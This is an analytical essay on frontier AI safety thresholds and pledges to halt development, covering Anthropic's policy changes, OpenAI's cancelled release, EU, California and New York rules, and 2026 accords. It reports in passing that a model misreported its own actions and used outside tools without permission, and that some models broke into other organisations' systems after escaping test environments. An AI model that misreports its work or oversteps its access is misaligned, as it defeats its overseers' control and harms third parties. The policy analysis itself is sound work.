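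Anthropic promised to be more open in place of the pause. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards and other safety work. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks.

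If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, its report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic could therefore state that the industry is imposing an unacceptable risk on the public and explain in the same report why it is continuing.

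### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic announced the change, one reason it gave was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests the company could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the evidence was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case.

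This explains why the thresholds did not persuade others. It is a weaker reason for dropping the promise to pause, because Anthropic could already handle ambiguity by adding the safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and that safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States. And it doubted that it could meet its own future standards alone. RAND has described its highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". However, paragraph IV prescribes a halt precisely when a company cannot build the necessary safeguards.

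The decision therefore rests mainly on the argument about competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Soares had raised much the same problem in 2023. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

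This argument is stronger when rivals are close behind. A company with a year's lead can stop for three months and still be ahead. A company whose rivals are three weeks behind would fall well behind them during the same pause, and the world would get a similar model almost as soon. The argument also depends on what the company would have achieved by staying ahead. Losing the lead matters much less if the company's safety research would have continued anyway or if its rivals would have copied the pause.

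Williams and Freund report another justification. Under the old policy, a company that declared it had crossed a high threshold would face very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave it an incentive not to make the declaration. Anthropic could have avoided the expense by defining its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### When Anthropic would still delay

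In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for accelerating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
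- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

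Neither promise to delay covers what may be the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build a highly capable model, and two of the rivals have excellent safeguards while the third has poor ones. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its rivals are safe. Anthropic also has to judge what rivals are doing in secret, and admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

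The old policy also had an exception for careless rivals, so the change is partly in the starting point. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if others did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. In practice, Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception publicly to continue under the old rule, whereas now it continues by default.

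Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 April, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is still in force, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause even in cases the appendix does not cover. These statements are reassuring about its intentions, but they add no obligation, because every company is free to pause.

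Other revisions changed who can check Anthropic's reasoning. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the choice of outside reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees; previously, all staff with regular clearance would have seen them. Other staff receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company, but fewer employees can now see all the evidence and object.

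### Was it better to be honest?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use its exception, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its own model added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection.

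They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They doubted that a Risk Report would get the same reaction, even one in which Anthropic concluded that the risk was too high. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

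The argument from honesty is persuasive only if the old promise had little effect. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but a promise that a company might break can still make it hesitate. Some people also lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the commitment was firmer than the footnote allowed.

Anthropic could have replaced the pause with smaller promises that did not depend on rivals. Williams and Freund suggested that it commit a minimum level of staff or spending to the Roadmap's goals, or require board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability. They also thought a company should push harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem.

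### Does the new policy fit the Seoul promise?

Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments but did not mention them in its announcement of version 3.0 or in the policy itself. Williams and Freund did not discuss them either. Nobody appears to have explained publicly how the new policy fits with paragraph IV.

In its defense, Anthropic could point out that the companies at Seoul reserved the right to change their approaches if they gave their reasons, and that it gave its reasons at length. It could also argue that the Seoul promise is separate from its own policy, and that it can still keep that promise by pausing.

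The first argument stretches the text, because a new approach to keeping a promise is different from a decision not to make it. The second is more plausible, but it leaves the Seoul promise empty. The companies had agreed to set out in their frameworks how they would stop. Anthropic's framework now does this only for a company that is clearly ahead or whose rivals are careful, and paragraph IV contains no such condition. Anthropic also no longer states a fixed level of risk that it will not exceed, so an outsider could not easily show that it had broken the promise.

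### Safeguards added at a threshold

Anthropic's experience with biological risks is good evidence that thresholds can constrain a company. Under its policy in May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a new model was far enough from a threshold or add the corresponding protections. It could not rule out that its models gave dangerous help with weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which include separate AI filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters, and it found that it could run them at a reasonable cost.

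In 2026, OpenAI rated the cyber abilities of its Astra model as Critical and added safeguards. The rating also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But only about two weeks after first reporting the evidence publicly, OpenAI decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. If it stopped work on the model in between, the stop was short and ended when OpenAI itself was satisfied. The requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a company can specify safeguards before building them.

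### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

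*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, gives the most detailed account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Yet it was better than earlier models at doing difficult tasks without human help, so OpenAI was giving up a product that many customers would have wanted.

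No published threshold seems to have required this decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not for deceiving users or exceeding instructions. Jain explained the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor and citing the model's lack of reliability.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which may be why the comparison led to a clear decision. But relying on it can allow the danger to grow. Suppose a model misreports its actions in 1 task out of 100 and does 50 tasks a day for a company. It makes one false report every two days. A successor that does 500 tasks a day with the same error rate makes five a day, although it does no worse on the test.

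OpenAI stopped a release but kept developing more capable models. Zeff reported that the company would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Paragraph IV would allow this, because a company that abandons one model may build another whose risks it can control. Still, OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product, and Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

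### A threshold met without a pause

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its expectations for future models. The filing was for a sale of shares worth roughly $58 billion to $64 billion at the planned price. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing, so Anthropic had a legal reason to judge this carefully that it would not have had with an ordinary safety report.

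Zinner compared the three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Outside evidence suggests the call was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of the Risk Report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic,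 still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by that date.

METR also spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI itself accounted for much of the change. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the forecasts behind the announcement.

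Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to carry out the security, logging, testing and reporting plans in its policy, but not to stop. It had already launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a goal for testing its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways round its filters for biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays to find such flaws.

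It is good that Anthropic prepared early, but this shows how much the new rule differs from the old one. Version 2.2 of its policy set a similar acceleration as the higher of two research thresholds and required any model that crossed it to be secured against theft by states. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke its exception for cases where rivals were careless. The comparison is inexact because the old threshold applied to a particular model, and Anthropic doubts that any of its released models has crossed the new one.

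Anthropic does not appear to have paused any work after the announcement. It told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. It does not seem to have said whether either of its promises to delay now applies. That would depend on what it knows about its competitors.

Two months earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This is consistent with the company believing that slowing down works only if everyone does it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the first version of the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He also thought its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to keep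 going when it reaches the threshold meant to signal runaway progress.

### Why the absence of halts is hard to interpret

No developer is publicly known to have ended work on a model because it could not bring the risk below a limit it had set. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, but it did so under a US government order rather than because of its own threshold.

This might mean that safeguards have always been good enough, or that companies have always either judged them good enough or changed the rule before it applied. The public record is not enough to tell which, because the same companies make the judgements and hold most of the evidence. A company could also have stopped a training run without telling anyone, although a company that did so for safety would have good reasons to publicise it.

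OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a valuable model. But its testers had seen the model misbehave, and customers would soon have noticed too. A halt under paragraph IV could require a company to give up a model that works well and that customers want, because of a small chance of a disaster that nobody has yet seen, and no company has publicly done that.

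## Thresholds in law and in the pledges of 2025 and 2026

If companies rarely conclude their own models are too dangerous, someone else could set the threshold or enforce it. Since 2025, the EU, California and New York have adopted rules on severe AI risks, and companies have signed two more pledges, one at the White House and one in Paris. In June 2026, the US government forced two models off the market. Each of these measures can be judged by who sets the threshold, whether work must stop when a model crosses it, and who can enforce that requirement.

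### A European halt rule with fines behind it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, but gives little detail on how. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted, to provide that detail. A company may sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, or find another way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

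Under the safety chapter, each company defines "systemic risk tiers" for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, although the company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, so that the company does not run out of thresholds as its models improve. The company must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

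A company must also add a safety margin for the uncertainty in its tests and safeguards, which the Seoul commitments did not include. If a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster and its best estimate is 1 in 10,300, it may go ahead under the Seoul text. With a twofold safety margin, it would need an estimate of 1 in 20,000 or lower. But the company picks both the margin and the tiers, so it can set both leniently.

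Under the code's halt rule, companies "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks and, if necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Seoul text did not require anyone to withdraw a released model. The halt rule also makes no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026, but it had already signed the European code, which requires it to stop if the risk is unacceptable. The two positions may never conflict in practice, because Anthropic itself defines which risks are acceptable.

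The main difference between the Act and the Seoul commitments is that a regulator enforces the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

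These fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, though the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account. The Commission's power is also less certain over a model still in training, because the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. Compliance with the part of the halt rule that covers development may therefore depend mostly on the company's good faith, as it did at Seoul.

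### California: more than 50 people, but no probability

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident has to happen in one of three ways:

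- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These disasters are much smaller than the ones companies had in mind. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so California's financial threshold is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's.

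The Californian definition still isn't a risk threshold, because it sets a minimum size for the harm but not a likelihood. Britain's workplace regulator, HSE, sets its limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's closest equivalent is the word "material". One company could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths as immaterial while another treats a 1 in 100,000 chance as material, and SB 53 gives no probability that would show either to be wrong.

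SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds. Each large company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations. The law does not require a company to stop when a model crosses one of these thresholds.

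Still, because the law requires a company to comply with its framework, a company that writes into it that it will halt a model above a certain level breaks the law if it doesn't. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. False or misleading statements about how the company is following its framework carry the same penalty. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest, so embarrassment is probably the stronger deterrent.

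SB 53 also covers models that a company does not release, which the Seoul text did not explicitly mention. The company must explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless it has agreed on another schedule.

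#### What the legal duty is attached to

Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law does not require the company to publish the change before relying on it, so a company could arguably loosen a threshold, release a model under the new threshold, and explain the change afterwards.

A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its more ambitious ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the policy.

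A dispute soon showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that were not in place. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Before 2026, the dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but it was now about whether the company had broken the law by not following a framework it wrote itself.

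Private citizens cannot sue under SB 53, but they can use other laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action brought against OpenAI under California's computer fraud statute after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Suits like this can make a company pay for harm, but only after it has happened.

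### New York's ban that didn't survive

New York came closest to setting a public limit. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

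Here a legislature set the threshold and attached a ban to it. "Unreasonable" is vague, and the G7 had used much the same word in 2023 with little effect. But in New York a court would have decided what it meant, and a developer that guessed wrong could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban did not cover development, so a company could have kept training a model it was not allowed to release.

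Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer contains the ban. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose the thresholds themselves. Legislators cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

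The rewrite removed the only passage in any of these laws in which elected politicians, rather than a company, would have said that some level of risk was too high. There were reasonable arguments for the change. A developer that releases a model online releases it in every state at once, and two different legal tests for the same launch could create a lot of legal work and add little safety. Nobody could have estimated the risk of critical harm precisely enough to predict whether a New York court would find it unreasonable.

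### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia did so after the summit.

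The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check independently. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

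None of the layers sets a level of risk or requires a company to stop. The companies also did not repeat their Seoul promise to define thresholds. The nearest thing to a limit is a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Read literally, it allows no intrusions. Mascellino connects it to recent failures, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. But the stated response to a failure is to remediate it, which a company can do while keeping the model in use.

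The accord's audit requirement goes further than the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. Under the accord, they must bring in an outside auditor to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. For example, a company might set an alarm to go off when a model can guide a novice through seven of the ten steps in making a pathogen. The auditor can confirm that the alarm goes off at seven steps, but the accord does not require the auditor to assess whether it should go off at three.

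Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the agreement and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The companies that joined the 2023 White House commitments had also expected regulation to follow, but Congress was still at an impasse three years later.

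The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A threshold could still appear in the internal standards, but each company will write its own standards.

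### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted the signing of another declaration, published by the French presidency as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which were among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion.

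The declaration's signatories cite the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork but do not repeat the promise to set thresholds. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak. The governments and companies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. The framework could include the shared thresholds that 27 governments planned in 2024 but never produced, though the declaration gives no date for the framework.

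The Paris text is more concrete than Seoul's about shutdown in one respect. Developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down the models they control, including models still in training or used only inside the company. Unlike the Seoul pledge, this is a promise of a kill switch, but it doesn't specify when a developer must use it. A company could therefore keep the promise without ever shutting down a model.

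In its most demanding sentence, the declaration commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. At Seoul, governments were only one of several parties that might contribute to a company's thresholds. The declaration's commitment would cover limits on risk only if national authorities adopted them.

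The language on outside testing is hedged more heavily. Developers will support such testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that sees no need for an outside evaluator could easily cite one of these phrases to justify not using one.

### When a government did the stopping

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026. Within days, officials began to doubt that its safeguards were as secure as the company had said. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had told the White House that users could bypass the safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade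 Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and then the government turned to export controls.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government gave permission to reactivate the models on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

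The disagreement was about residual risk, which is what matters under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had judged the model safe enough with its filters in place, but officials judged that it wasn't. Under the Seoul text, the company's assessment would have been final. In June the government made the final decision instead, and the model came off the market within hours or days rather than after a court case.

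But the decision was not based on a published threshold. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official told Fox Business the cause was Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with weaknesses in the model. That complaint is about conduct, and it does not tell other developers how hard a model's safeguards must be to bypass. Export controls are also an odd tool for preventing misuse. The letter did not cover Americans, even those who wanted help with a cyberattack, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users.

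The government has since become more involved before models are released. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system. A June executive order set up a supposedly voluntary framework under which the government can see leading models up to 30 days before launch, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration has not published the framework, so the public doesn't know which models it covers or what threshold, if any, it contains.

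A secret limit is a poor basis for safety work, because a company cannot design safeguards to meet a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat friendly and unfriendly companies alike. Secrecy has some uses, since an attacker could learn from a detailed list of what officials fear. The Commerce Department could instead do what HSE did after Canvey Island, and turn the Fable 5 case into a published standard by explaining what the extra safeguards had to achieve.

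### Did the Seoul promise get harder or softer?

| Instrument | Who sets the threshold? | Must work stop? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 2025 | The company | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| SB 53, California | The company | Only if its own framework says so | The state attorney general |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | The company | Only if its own framework says so | The state attorney general |
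| White House accord, 2026 | Nobody | No | Nobody |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nobody so far | No, but the company must be able to shut a model down | Nobody |
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Officials, without publishing it | Access for foreign nationals had to stop | The US government |

People who think the promise has become more binding can point to the top half of the table. The Seoul pledge carried no penalty for a company that never published a framework, and eight of the twenty signatories had published none that METR counted by December 2025. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and forbids them to mislead the public about it, and in Europe a regulator can order a recall. Even the accord, which has no legal force, requires companies to hire someone to check their controls. A threshold is of little use if nobody checks it, so it is reasonable to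 count audits as progress even when they come without a numerical threshold.

The accord's supporters also see it as a beginning. Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño considered it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

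The argument that governments and companies have retreated is based on the wording of the pledges. Several companies that accepted the halt clause at Seoul signed further pledges in 2026, and neither text repeats the clause. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the White House pact "deliberately light-touch" and sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks (Duball).

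Neither 2026 pledge cancels the Seoul commitments. Omitting a promise to halt is weaker evidence of retreat than openly withdrawing it would be, but the timing makes that evidence stronger. In May 2024 the thresholds concerned models that did not yet exist, so companies gave up little by promising to stop. By the time companies signed the accord, OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical for cyberattacks. The texts that companies were willing to sign no longer included a promise to halt once it would have applied to products they were about to sell.

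The laws also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. When a framework was voluntary, a company that set itself a strict threshold and missed it suffered only embarrassment. Once the law requires a company to follow its framework, an attorney general can sue over a broken promise, and a vague promise is nearly impossible to break. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise writing "may" instead of "will". It is hard to say how much this has mattered so far, since xAI was already describing procedures it "may utilize" in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53.

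Legislators could remove that incentive by setting a minimum standard, which none of the three laws does. They could, for instance, prohibit companies from releasing a model that gives more than a set level of help with a biological weapon unless an independent tester has tried and failed to break its safeguards. The minimum would apply whatever a company's framework said, so the company would gain nothing by being vague. The test would need constant revision and would sometimes be wrong, as HSE's limits sometimes are.
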